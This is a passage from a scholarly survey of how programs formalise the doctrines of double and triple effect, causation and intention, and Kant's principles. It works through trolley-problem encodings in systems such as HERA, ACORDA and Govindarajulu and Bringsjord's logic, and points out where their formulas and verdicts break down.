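*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart home that ran a reimplementation of HERA. In its example, a fire breaks out at night and people need the lights on to see their way out. The developers had given "lights on" a utility of −1, because lighting uses resources, and "people are safe" a utility of +10. "Lights on" was therefore a negative means to a good end, so the system ruled out evacuation. Dennis and Fisher report that the developers could not agree on a fix. They now lean towards treating resource use as a further effect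 of the lights being on.

With that change, an intervention can cancel the cost while the lights stay on, so the cost is a side effect and the evacuation can go ahead. But this is the same change that turned the first encoding of Footbridge into the second, with electricity in place of the man's life. Anyone who accepts it for the lights but rejects it for the man needs a reason from outside the equations.

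In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Warren Quinn (1989) changed the doctrine rather than the description. Responding to objections by Bennett and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, he extended it to any choice in which the agent directly intends to affect someone in a way that harms that person, even if the agent doesn't intend the harm. He did so because an agent who makes such a choice presumes that the victim is available for the agent's purposes.

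A programmer could apply this by checking all the events that involve the man for but-for causes of the rescue, then checking separately whether those events harm him. The second encoding of Footbridge fails because the impact saves the five and also kills him. Switch passes because nothing that happens to the man contributes to the rescue. The boat case also seems to fail, since the crew need the man out of the boat and he drowns as a result. A defender of the crew could reply that he would have drowned anyway.

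This seems the most promising of the three replies, because nobody has to decide where an impact ends and a death begins, but it does require a record of which events affect which people. Lindner and Bentzen's models contain such a record, used for a principle taken from Kant, but the programmer writes the record by hand. If he records that the death affects the man but forgets to record that the impact does, the push passes the test again.

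### Deleting the man instead of his death

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, avoid the question of where the impact ends by also removing the *entities involved* in the harm. On their account, a harm is a side effect of achieving some good if the good would still come about without those entities. Otherwise the harm is a means. Their program stores all its information as a set of logical statements, so it can remove a person by deleting every statement that mentions him.

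In Footbridge, the deletion removes the push, the impact and the death. The trolley rolls on and kills the five, so the death is a means under both encodings. In Loop, the trolley comes round and kills the five, so the death is again a means. In Switch, the trolley still leaves the main track, so the death is a side effect. In all three cases, the deletion test gives the verdict that double effect is supposed to give.

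The formula in the preprint does not match this description. Let Γ be the set of all statements, f the harm and g the good effect, and let ⊙(f) be the set of names that occur in f. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) as the statements in Γ that contain *none* of those names. To show that f is a means, the program should therefore prove that g fails from this reduced set:

⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) ⊢ ¬Holds(g, t₂)

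The sign ⊢ means that the program can prove the right side from the left, and t₂ is a time later than the harm. The preprint instead has:

Γ − ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) ⊢ ¬Holds(g, t₂)

The set ⊗ excludes the statements about the man, so subtracting it from Γ keeps only those statements and discards the rest, including any about the five that don't mention him. This is probably a slip, since the surrounding prose describes the deletion correctly, but a programmer who copied the formula would build a different test from the one described.

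Even the corrected test depends on how the harm is worded, because it deletes every name that occurs in the harm. If the programmer writes the harm in Footbridge as `dead(man)`, the program deletes the man, the five die, and the test counts the death as a means. If he writes it as `killed_by(man, trolley)`, the program also deletes the trolley, nothing threatens the five, and the test counts the death as a side effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord noticed a related difficulty with a bat that breaks a window, where deleting the objects involved in the blow also removes the window. They call their definition "far from perfect" and offer it as a first cut.

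Deleting a person can also remove things unrelated to his death. In Switch, the man on the side track might be the engineer who repaired the switch that morning, and the program might infer from his repair that the switch works. Deleting him then makes the switch fail and the five die, so the test counts his death as a means, even though it helped nobody. If the programmer had instead stated that the switch works, the test would count his death as a side effect.

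### When more than one cause is enough

The but-for test has another weakness, unrelated to how the impact is described. It fails when an outcome has a second sufficient cause, as with Suzy's and Billy's rocks. In pre-emption, one cause brings about the outcome before another can. In duplicative overdetermination, two causes operate together and either would have been enough. Lindner and Bentzen concede that their definition cannot handle the case of a man who has swallowed a deadly poison and then dies from a gunshot, but their own examples don't need a stronger one.

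HERA's boat case has the same problem. The big man would have drowned with the ship if nobody had thrown him out, so by Lindner and colleagues' definition, throwing him into the sea does not cause his death. HERA counts only the consequences that the act causes, so it leaves out his death. Counting it would not change the verdict, since three saved lives outweigh one, but omitting it gives an odd account of what the crew did.

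In other cases the verdict does change. Suppose the agent on the footbridge shoves two men who are roped together, each heavy enough to stop the trolley alone. Using the first encoding, which correctly forbids shoving one man, let D₁ and D₂ stand for the two deaths:

- D₁ = S and D₂ = S
- F = (1 − D₁) × (1 − D₂)

If an intervention cancels either death, the other still stops the trolley. Neither death is a but-for cause of the rescue, so both are side effects. The utilities add up to −2 + 5 = 3, and HERA permits the push. An agent who may not kill one man to save the five may therefore kill two, if the second death is unnecessary. The deletion test gives the same result if the program describes each man separately, because deleting one man leaves the other on the track.

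Cancelling both deaths at once would expose the problem, but HERA's definition tests only one variable at a time. Lindner and colleagues mention more elaborate definitions by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, which allow combinations of variables to be causes, but set them aside as irrelevant to their purposes.

Berreby and colleagues took a different approach in their 2018 program, which traces what actually happened before considering alternatives. It keeps the relations of consequence and prevention from 2015, renamed *causes* and *prevents*. When the second event is someone's free choice, the program instead records that the first event *enabled* or *excluded* it. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, then Pat causes the harm and John enables it. By this method, both impacts in the two-man push would prevent the crash with the five, since each stops the trolley.

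Counterfactuals come in afterwards, as four separate properties of a causal link that the program has already found:

- *Counterfactual validity*: the outcome would not have happened if the agent had chosen otherwise and everything else had stayed the same.
- *Cruciality*: no other course of action could have produced the outcome.
- *Extrinsic necessity*: the outcome would have happened without the agent's choice, whatever anyone did.
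- *Elicited necessity*: after the agent's choice, nobody could have stopped the outcome.

To check them, the program simulates the alternatives. In one example, Paul finds an injured driver, gives first aid, takes him to safety and calls for help, and the driver recovers fully. Without the call, the driver would recover only partly, so the call is counterfactually valid. But Paul could then have helped him with muscle rehabilitation, which also leads to full recovery, so the call is not crucial. A driver who hits a jaywalker just before another car would have done so still causes the harm, but the program can report separately that the harm was unavoidable. Berreby and colleagues leave how much that matters to a moral principle, and they leave identifying pre-emption and overdetermination to future work.

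Sarmiento and colleagues address both directly. Their main example concerns a village whose water plant fails if pollution in a lake reaches a threshold. One factory makes speakers and another makes life-saving medicines, and the medicine factory's wastewater treatment is broken. If both start production at once, either factory's discharge would be enough to cut off the water. By the but-for test, neither factory caused the villagers to lose their water, even though the factories' pollution cut it off.

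Sarmiento and colleagues replace the but-for test with legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome and would not have been sufficient without it. The speaker factory's discharge forms one such set, and the medicine factory's discharge and its broken treatment plant form another. Both factories are therefore causes when they start together.

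If the speaker factory starts a few hours earlier, only that factory is a cause. The program counts an event's effect only if the event changed something, and the pollution is already over the threshold by the time the medicine factory's waste arrives. The 2018 rules by Berreby and colleagues lack this restriction. They count any of an event's listed effects that hold afterwards, even if they already held before, so the late discharge would be a cause too.

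The dominant definition of causation in computer science, by Halpern and Judea Pearl, handles such cases by holding other variables fixed during the test. Sarmiento and colleagues reject it because the fixed values can contradict the model's own equations, as Halpern concedes. They want a strictly factual account of what caused what, with blame considered later. That is a good reason for a court or an accident report, but it is less clear that it matters for double effect, which already requires the programmer to imagine a trolley hitting a man without killing him.

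A larger obstacle is that their program does not cover prevention, which they also leave to future work. The five people on the track are alive at the start and stay alive. Because no later event made this true, the only cause the program can find for it is the initial state. To judge Footbridge, a programmer would have to add a relation like the 2018 program's *prevents*, or specify that the good effect is the trolley stopping.

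The NESS test does not depend on this kind of program. Sarmiento and colleagues note that the philosopher Sander Beckers has expressed it in structural equations, the form HERA uses. In a later paper, *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers requires both that the agent's action caused the outcome and that the agent was aware of the action's possible moral consequences.

In the roped-men model, the NESS test counts each death as a cause of the rescue, so HERA would forbid the push. The test does not help with the second encoding of Footbridge, where the impact alone is enough to stop the trolley and the man's death is not a necessary element of any set of conditions sufficient to save the five.

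## Representing what the agent intends

People can judge the same movement differently depending on why someone makes it. In an example from Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018), a man raises his hand and hits a woman who has suddenly got up from her chair. Observers may blame him more if he meant to hit her than if he was only eager to answer a question. Similarly, in Switch, one agent might divert the trolley to save the five, and another because he hates the man on the side track. HERA's but-for test and the deletion test both classify the man's death as a side effect in either case, because neither test takes the agent's aims as input. HERA does record the agent's intentions, but the programmer enters them by hand.

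A utility function alone can't represent what an agent intends. Counting −1 for each death gives Switch and Loop the same numbers, but the agent needs the trolley to hit somebody only in Loop. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord add that people may value an outcome highly without intending it. Most people would love to win a million dollars, but they don't intend to, because they know it's unlikely.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also imagine two self-driving systems with the same utility function, each of which hits a dog to avoid hitting a person. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill them whenever it can, so the doctrine of double effect permits only the other system's choice. This example is less convincing, since a liking for killing dogs would normally appear in the utility function as a positive number. The example also leaves open whether utilities would be enough if the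 program also represented the agent's beliefs about what causes what.

### Intention from the structure of the act

In *Universal moral grammar*, John Mikhail derives an agent's intention from how a story describes the act. On his account, a listener sorts the events by time and cause, identifies the harms and benefits, and arranges the act as a tree. The trunk runs from the agent's action to the good result, through every step that helps produce it. Other consequences branch off as side effects. Unless the story suggests otherwise, the listener assumes that the agent wants the good result and therefore intends the steps on the trunk.

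In Footbridge, the trunk runs from the push through the collision to the rescue. In Switch, the five are safe once the trolley leaves the main track, so the collision with the man is on a branch. In Loop, the collision is on the trunk again. Mikhail treats the collision as battery, the legal term for harmful contact without consent. Because battery is already a wrong, he doesn't have to decide whether the man who pushes also intends a death. This avoids the closeness problem much as Quinn's version of the doctrine does.

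Under the assumption of good intentions, a man who throws the switch out of hatred gets the same tree as a rescuer unless the storyteller mentions the hatred. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also think Mikhail's notation is not formal enough for a program to run.

### An explicit intention operator

In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's logic, I(a, t, φ) means that agent a intends at time t that φ be true, and similar operators stand for knowledge, belief and obligation. These operators are needed because ordinary logic lets a program replace any name with another name for the same thing. Suppose an agent knows that the knife's owner is the killer, but not that Moe is the killer. If Moe owns the knife, a program that treats knowledge as an ordinary relation will wrongly infer that the agent knows Moe is the killer. A separate operator prevents this substitution. Intention needs the same protection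 because an agent in Loop might intend to hit the heavy object on the track without thinking of it as a man.

An act complies with their version of double effect if it meets these conditions:

- **F1:** The act itself is not forbidden.
- **F2:** The net utility of its effects, added up to a chosen time horizon, exceeds a threshold γ.
- **F3:** The agent intends at least one good effect (F3a), and the program cannot prove that he intends a bad one (F3b).
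- **F4:** No bad effect is a means to a good one, according to the deletion test.

Their informal version also requires that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all. They left this condition out of the program because it involves difficult counterfactual reasoning.

They tested one case like Switch and one like Footbridge, each with two people on the main track instead of five. A death has a utility of −1, everything else has 0, and γ is 0.5. One death against two averted deaths gives a net gain of 1 at each moment counted, so F2 holds in both cases. The informal version of this condition requires the good to outweigh the harm by a significant amount, but with these numbers a net gain of one life is always enough.

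| Step | Switch case | Footbridge case |
|---|---|---|
| Statements in the encoding | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the act | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the act | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| F1, F3a and F3b | Hold | Hold |
| F4 | Holds (0.49 s) | Fails (0.055 s) |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b took another 0.57 seconds for the two cases together.

The intention that satisfies F3a comes from an axiom that the agent ought to save both people on the track. A rule of the logic turns a duty that the agent believes he has into an intention. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would have preferred the program to derive the duty from more basic premises. They defend the axiom by comparing it with experiments that explicitly ask people to save the victims, but Hauser and colleagues asked only whether the act was permissible.

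F3b, the ban on intending harm, does not distinguish the two cases. It is met whenever the program cannot prove that the agent intends the man's death. No axiom gives the agent a duty to kill the man, and the program does not infer that someone who intends the rescue also intends the steps that lead to it. The push therefore meets F3b, and only F4, which does not refer to intention, separates the cases. The intention operator would matter for the man who throws the switch out of hatred, but only if the programmer added an axiom that he intends the death.

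### Inferring intention from a choice

In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) infer what someone intended from what they chose. They represent the choice as an influence diagram, a graph of decisions, states of the world and utilities, with arrows showing which affect which. The program first finds the plan with the highest expected utility. It then removes some of the events that the plan would cause and looks for the best plan again. If the best plan changes, the agent intends those events, provided that removing fewer of them would not have changed it.

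In Switch, the agent would throw the switch even if the man would survive, so he doesn't intend the man's death. In Loop, he would still throw the switch if the trolley would hit the man without killing him, but not if it would miss him. He therefore intends the trolley to hit the man, but doesn't intend the man to die.

The method applies to whole plans as well as single acts. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a layout with one person on the main track, five on the side track, and a second switch that leads from the side track to an empty one. Throwing the first switch sends the trolley towards the five. They expect people to find this permissible if the agent also intends to throw the second switch, because then nobody will die.

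An observer rarely knows what another person values, so the program simulates many possible agents. It draws their values and norms at random from a prior distribution, computes what each agent would do, and keeps those whose choice matches the one observed. It then estimates the probability that the real agent intended harm as the proportion of the remaining agents who did. Few agents in the prior distribution want anyone dead, so the program assigns a low probability of intended harm to someone who kills one person to save five, and a higher probability to someone who kills two strangers to save one.

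To test the model, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues showed 100 people recruited online 11 trolley layouts. Each track held one, two or five strangers or the brother of the agent, Hank. In every layout reported, Hank had thrown the switch. Participants said whether this was permissible, whether he did it in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track. They also estimated how much more he valued loved ones than strangers.

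Participants were always more likely to infer an intention to save than to kill. They inferred an intention to kill most often when the act killed at least as many people as it saved, or when Hank's brother was on the side track. Killing two strangers to save one stranger seemed highly impermissible to participants, but they were more accepting when the person saved was Hank's brother. The number of deaths doesn't easily explain this difference, because it is the same in both cases.

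The model's permissibility score gives a weight of 0.8 to the inferred intention and 0.2 to the number of lives saved minus the number lost. Its predictions correlated with the average answers at R = 0.97, or 0.95 with three adjustable parameters instead of five. One of these parameters made a brother worth 30 strangers. All 11 layouts had the shape of Switch, so the fit supports the model's account of how people infer motives but does not test the claim that people judge Loop more harshly because the agent intends the person to be hit. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues relied on earlier findings that people judge Loop less permissible than Switch.

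### Intention and blame as counterfactuals

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention with structural equations and treats blame separately. It starts from an epistemic state, which consists of a set of possible causal models, a probability for each, and a utility for every complete outcome.

The degree of blameworthiness depends on how much an act raised the probability of an outcome. For an act a, an alternative a′ and an outcome φ:

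δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

db(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

Here c is the cost of an act to the agent, and N is larger than any cost. When N is large, cost does little to excuse the agent. The agent's degree of blameworthiness for φ is the highest value of db over all the alternatives.

In Switch, the man is certain to die if the agent throws the switch and certain to live if the agent refrains. If neither act has a cost, an agent who throws the switch has a blameworthiness of 1, the maximum, for the man's death. But an agent who refrains also scores 1 for the deaths of the five, so the measure doesn't determine which act to choose. If the man had a 30% chance of clinging to the tunnel wall, as Foot imagined, the score for throwing the switch would fall to 0.7. If throwing it injured the agent at a cost of 4, with N set to 10, the score for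 refraining would be (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6.

Blameworthiness can be calculated from probabilities other than the agent's own. For example, a doctor may believe that a drug is harmless because he was too lazy to read the warnings. Halpern would use the probabilities the doctor should have had.

An agent can intend an outcome and still have a blameworthiness of 0 for it. In an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith, but if he hadn't, a man called Black would have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith. If Black was certain to succeed, the poisoning made no difference to whether Smith died, so Jones's blameworthiness for the death is 0 even though he intended to kill. Halpern accepts this result and points out that such certainty is unrealistic. If there is any chance that Black would fail, the score is positive.

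The definition of intention uses a different comparison. An agent intends to affect an outcome by doing a if that outcome belongs to a set that meets two conditions:

1. If everything in the set were going to turn out as it does under a anyway, some alternative to a would be at least as good.
2. No smaller part of the set has this property.

An agent who already had what he wanted would have no further reason to act. To intend a particular result, he must also regard it as the best result he considers possible. If a patient dies in a risky operation, the surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived but did not intend the death.

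In this trolley calculation, the man's death has a utility of −1, the deaths of the five −5, and the effort of throwing the switch −0.1, so throwing the switch gives a total of −1.1. As before, T, D and F stand for the switch, the man's death and the deaths of the five. H is 1 if the trolley hits the man. The table shows the utility of not throwing the switch when one result of throwing it happens anyway.

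| Case | Equations | Result that happens anyway | Utility of refraining | Does the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | D = T; F = 1 − T | The five survive | 0 | Yes |
| Switch | D = T; F = 1 − T | The man dies | −6 | No |
| Loop, separate hit | H = T; D = H; F = 1 − H | The trolley hits the man | −1 | Yes |
| Loop, separate hit | H = T; D = H; F = 1 − H | The man dies | −6 | No |
| Loop, no separate hit | D = T; F = 1 − D | The man dies | −1 | Yes |

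Whether the agent in Loop intends to kill therefore depends on whether the model has a separate variable for the hit. HERA's verdict on Footbridge depended on the same choice, but Halpern offers a criterion for making it. The model without a separate hit is appropriate if the agent cannot imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him. This makes the choice of variables a claim about the agent's mind, which can be true or false. Oddly, if two agents do the same thing, only the one who cannot imagine the man surviving the hit intends his death.

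The definition handles the case of two men roped together on the footbridge better than HERA's but-for test does. If either man were going to die and stop the trolley anyway, the agent would do better not to push, so under the definition the agent intends each death.

When there are more than two options, what the agent counts as intending can depend on which alternatives the programmer compares. In one of Halpern's examples, someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Another job pays the same and would please his parents. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if his choice is compared with not working, but only to impress her if it is compared with the other job. Halpern lets the programmer choose the comparison and accepts that people may disagree about the right one.

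Another example shows a problem with combining the definition and double effect. Suppose the man on the side track in Switch is about to blow up ten other people. Under the definition, an agent who throws the switch intends both to kill him and to save the five, which seems right. But double effect forbids intended killing, so it would forbid throwing the switch here, where doing so saves fifteen people, even though it permits it in the original case, where doing so saves five.

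### The dispute over triple effect

The doctrine of triple effect uses the distinction between "because" and "in order to" to permit turning the trolley in Loop. In *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, Otsuka (2008) attributes the view that turning it is permissible to most moral philosophers.

Pereira and Saptawijaya encode the distinction by giving Loop two possible endings, `standing_hitting` if the man was already on the side track and `placing_hitting` if the agent shoved him onto it. Their triple effect rule counts only the second as an intentional killing:

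`intentional_killing <- end(save_men,placing_hitting).`

ACORDA therefore permits turning the trolley towards a man who is already on the track, but forbids shoving a man onto it. Pereira and Saptawijaya argue that in the first case the program only has to observe that an obstacle is there, while in the second it has to assume a further act that creates one. The distinction is clear, but it concerns how the man got onto the track rather than what the agent is trying to do. If an agent turns the trolley because he wants the man dead, the ending is still `standing_hitting` and the act is still permitted.

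Govindarajulu and Bringsjord claim that their double effect conditions already include triple effect, which allows harm as a means if the agent does not explicitly intend it. Applying triple effect in their system means dropping F4 and keeping F3b. They did not run Loop, but it would pass with the same kind of axioms, since the program could not prove that the agent intends harm. Footbridge would pass too, because the push failed only F4. Triple effect is supposed to forbid the push, so a programmer would have to add an intention to hit the man or a rule for deriving one from the agent's plan.

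*The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao, 2008) reconstructs Kamm's own, more detailed argument before criticising it. Kamm distinguishes two threats to the five in Loop. The trolley first threatens them from the front, and turning it creates a new threat from behind. The man's presence removes the new threat, and with it an objection to turning the trolley, but it is not the purpose of turning it.

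Kamm argues that someone who will act only if the action has a certain effect does not necessarily intend that effect. In her example, a host wants to give a party to have fun but isn't willing to clean up the mess alone. The guests will feel indebted and help, and the host would not give the party otherwise. The host therefore gives the party *because* the guests will feel indebted, but not *in order to* make them feel indebted.

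Kamm relies instead on three marks of intention from the philosopher Michael Bratman. People who intend a result look for ways to bring it about, try another way if the first fails, and avoid forming intentions that conflict with it. She argues that the agent in Loop need not do any of this. He doesn't search for ways to hit the man. If the trolley were going to jump over the man, the agent need not be willing to give it an extra push so that it hits him. He could also turn the trolley and then, without inconsistency, try to pull the man to safety.

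The two counterfactual definitions of intention give different results for Kamm's party case. Under Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' definition, the host intends the guests to feel indebted, because if they didn't, the best plan would be to have no party. Halpern's definition supports Kamm's view that the host does not intend this, because the host would still want the party for the fun if the guests were going to feel indebted anyway.

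Halpern's definition can even give Kamm's verdict on Loop. The table used F = 1 − H, which means that hitting the man is enough to save the five. Kamm's two threats suggest a different equation, in which the agent must turn the trolley *and* it must hit the man:

F = 1 − (T × H)

The same people live and die under each act. But now, if the agent refrains and the man is hit anyway, the trolley still kills the five from the front, and the utility is −6. The agent therefore does not intend the hit. In Footbridge, the push only causes the man to be hit, so F = 1 − H remains the natural equation and the agent does intend the hit. This separates Loop from Footbridge, as triple effect requires.

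But the new equation is too lenient in other cases. It also fits Thomson's surgeon if T stands for the whole operation and H for removing the healthy patient's organs. Removing them saves nobody unless the surgeon also transplants them, so the definition implies that he doesn't intend to remove them. A programmer can avoid this by modelling the transplant as a separate step that follows from the removal, but then whether the surgeon counts as intending the removal depends on how finely the programmer divides the operation.

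Liao doubts that Kamm's distinction applies to Loop. The host plausibly wants fun and treats the mess as a separate obstacle. It is much less plausible that the agent in Loop wants to stop the trolley from hitting the five *from the front*, because a collision from behind would be just as lethal. He wants the trolley not to hit them at all. This is a good objection to Kamm's account of the agent's aims, but it doesn't affect the equation above, where F represents only whether the five die.

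Bratman's first two marks, as Kamm interprets them, also exclude clear cases of intention. Liao imagines a guest whose mortal enemy, who is severely allergic to nuts, asks him for a tray of them. The guest notices that the nuts would kill his enemy and passes the tray. He hadn't looked for a way to kill his enemy, and he won't try again if the enemy decides not to eat, but he still intends to kill him.

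Liao's most serious objection is that the distinction may not matter morally. Suppose someone invites a rich friend to an expensive restaurant to enjoy his company, but only because the friend will insist on paying. The host does not invite him in order to make him pay, yet still seems to take advantage of him. The agent in Loop takes advantage of the man on the track in the same way, for other people's benefit. Even if a program represented Kamm's distinction perfectly, its designers would have to answer this objection before letting the program use the distinction to permit a killing.

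Liao also points out that Quinn's doctrine may permit Loop without triple effect. Quinn suggested that using people in a harmful way requires a greater benefit to justify it, which is weaker than forbidding it. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's system, this would mean raising γ when F4 fails instead of rejecting the act. But the higher threshold would also apply to Footbridge, so enough people on the main track would justify the push.

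### What a system has to expose

Checking whether a machine complies with double effect requires access to its intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require a system to make available, at any time, at least what it intends and which acts are prohibited for it. They contrast this "gray box" with a black box that takes in observations and produces actions. They consider a black box impossible to verify, because an inspector who asked what it intends would have to trust it to report its internal states honestly.

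A classical planner meets part of this requirement easily, because someone gives it an explicit goal. Each action in its plan has preconditions and effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest treating one effect as a means to another if the first is a precondition of an action in the plan and a later action produces the second. This test would not identify the harm in Footbridge as a means if the plan contains only the agent's own act. The agent pushes the man, and the trolley then hits him and stops, so no action in the plan has the man being hit as a precondition.

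Systems that learn to maximise a reward are harder to inspect. In the decision models that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord discuss, maximising reward is the only goal and each state of the world is a single unit, so there is no separate good or bad effect to intend. They propose splitting states into variables and adding explicit goals. A trained neural network may perform well without providing either. A language model can write out its reasons before acting, but an inspector who relies on them is again trusting the system's own report.

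The counterfactual definitions suggest that an inspector could test for intent without such reports, by changing the scene and observing whether the system's choice changes. A system that still throws the switch when the main track is empty is not doing so to save anyone. If a system turns the trolley in Loop only when a man is on the side track, Kamm and her critics would still disagree about whether it intends to hit him.

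## Applying different principles to the same case

A verdict depends on both the principle and the encoding. A programmer can separate their effects by keeping the facts, acts and causal rules fixed and changing only the principle.

### Systems with exchangeable principles

HERA contains several principles that all use the same causal agency models. Lindner and colleagues argue that a robot should not depend on a single moral theory. More people are likely to accept an act if several principles permit it, and if the principles conflict, the robot can hesitate and ask a human.

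Besides double effect, Lindner and colleagues define a utilitarian principle, which permits only the options with the highest total utility, and a Pareto principle, which forbids an option only if another is better in some respect and worse in none. In Switch, somebody dies under each option who would live under the other, so the Pareto principle permits both. In the sinking-boat case, the biggest passenger drowns either way, but throwing him out saves the other three, so the Pareto principle forbids keeping him aboard. They demonstrate the principles on these two cases and on the care robot that lies to Mr Smith.

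Berreby and colleagues divided the work further in their 2017 framework. An action model simulates what happens, and a causal model records what led to what. A "model of the Good" scores the events, and a "model of the Right" uses the causal record and the scores to reach verdicts. They tested eight principles on a medical case rather than a trolley case. A doctor can give 100 patients one of three experimental treatments. One of these, Gamma, cures 50 patients, but 30 of those cures require organs from the 30 patients who die.

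| Treatment | Cured | Died | Unchanged | Total if helpfulness is good | Total if respecting the right to life is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

If the doctor values helpfulness, a cure counts for the treatment, a death counts against it, and an unchanged patient counts neither way. The program's clause for act utilitarianism, which permits only the act with the best total, then permits only Gamma. If the doctor instead values respect for the right to life, the program treats any event that involves people as good unless it violates that right. Unchanged patients now count as much as cured ones, and the same clause permits only Alpha, the treatment that cures the fewest.

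Rule utilitarianism judges the rule that an act falls under, and it permits all three treatments in both runs. Berreby and colleagues put them under one rule, "uncertain cures", with a total of −5 + 5 + 20 = 20 in the first run. If Alpha had its own rule, the program would forbid it in that run. Double effect forbids Alpha in the first run because the deaths outnumber the cures. But the printed clause for this condition refers to `benefitsCosts`, while the program's name for the principle is `benCosts`. If the program were run as printed, the clause would never apply and double effect would permit Alpha.

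Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, put each moral theory in a separate file. The file specifies whether consequences matter, who counts morally, and which principles apply. Each principle is a short label, such as `kill`, marked as good or bad. They wrote files for utilitarianism, egoism, Christian divine command theory and Kantianism, and worked through three cases by argument rather than by running a reasoner. One case is a version of Switch in which a control system decides for a railway company. Utilitarianism favours switching, and so does egoism on the company's behalf, because five deaths would bring worse publicity than one. Divine command theory and Kantianism forbid switching.

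The files alone cannot produce these verdicts. In the Kantian file, the label `mereMeans` represents Kant's ban on using people, so whoever builds the reasoner still has to work out when someone is being treated merely as a means.

### Kant's rule against using people

Immanuel Kant's second formulation of the categorical imperative, his supreme moral rule, requires us to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. Lindner and Bentzen define both terms for causal models. The programmer lists the goals of each act and records which people each act and consequence affects, and whether the effect is positive or negative. An act treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects them negatively.

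They offer two definitions of treating someone as a means. Let a be the act, v an act or consequence, and g a goal of a. Let x ⇝ y mean that x is a but-for cause of y.

- **Narrow reading:** a person is treated as a means if some v affects them, a ⇝ v, and v ⇝ g for some g.
- **Broad reading:** a person is treated as a means if some v affects them and a ⇝ v.

The narrow reading covers people whose involvement helps to achieve the goal, while the broad reading covers everyone the act affects. On either reading, an act is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

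In Lindner and Bentzen's model of Switch, the goals are that each of the five survives. They would all survive even if pulling the lever did not kill the man, so on the narrow reading he is not a means and the agent may pull it. On the broad reading he is a means because pulling the lever causes his death, and since none of the goals benefits him, the agent is not allowed to pull it.

The narrow verdict depends on an entry missing from the Switch model. In the model of a false promise, where Bob borrows $100 from Alice and intends never to repay it, Lindner and Bentzen record that the borrowing affects Alice negatively. In Switch, they record that the man's death affects him, but not that pulling the lever does. A careful programmer might add this, since it is plainly bad for him. Pulling the lever is a but-for cause of the five surviving, so the man would then count as a means, and the narrow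 reading too would forbid pulling it.

The rule can also forbid acts that harm nobody. Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice pleased. Bob's only goal is Celia's happiness, and he achieves it by making Alice happy, which affects Alice. He therefore treats Alice merely as a means, and both readings forbid the gift. If Bob adds Alice's happiness to his goals, the gift becomes permissible even if nothing else changes. Lindner and Bentzen point out that this is demanding, because a taxi passenger would have to include the driver's earnings among the goals of the journey.

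In other cases the Kantian rule is more permissive than double effect. Amputating Bob's leg to save his life harms him as a means to a good end, which a strict version of double effect forbids. The Kantian rule permits it because the goal benefits Bob. The rule forbids suicide, one of Kant's own examples, in Lindner and Bentzen's model because they make death the goal and argue that a person who no longer exists cannot benefit from it. But if the programmer entered the end of Bob's pain as the goal, and as good for him, the model would have the same structure as the amputation and the rule would permit the act. Kant's conclusion therefore depends on a premise about death that the programmer adds.

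Other programs with a Kantian principle implement different rules. Berreby and colleagues forbid an act if it causes any event that involves people and is not itself an aim of the act. This rule would forbid even a harmless treatment that cures some patients and leaves the rest unchanged, because their program records "no change" as an event involving those patients. Rautenbach and Keet say that the worker in Switch is treated as a means to saving lives, although the five would be just as safe if he were not there.

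The definitions also give different results for Mia, an injured alcoholic who is drunk and asks her care robot for another drink. Rautenbach and Keet conclude that refusing would treat her merely as a means to the robot's goal of healing her. Under Lindner and Bentzen's definitions, the robot may refuse, because its goal benefits Mia and it therefore treats her as an end. So the name of a moral theory is a poor guide to what a program will do. Two philosophers and a computer scientist who classified systems for Tolmeijer and colleagues could not agree, even after several rounds, on which ethical theory the systems in four of the papers implemented.

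### The universal-law test

Kant's first formulation tests whether the agent could will that everyone follow the reasoning behind the act. In 2018, Lindner and Bentzen wrote that formalising this test was an open problem. Earlier work had suggested suitable kinds of logic without giving the details. Lavanya Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) wrote the test in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, and implemented it in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

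Rautenbach and Keet describe another proof-assistant framework by Benzmüller and colleagues, which takes true-or-false facts and returns a verdict with an explanation. In its data protection example, the program derives that a European citizen's data ought to be erased if someone has processed it unlawfully. Rautenbach and Keet object that the framework works only where people have set clear rules beforehand. It could not decide whether a benefit outweighs a harm.

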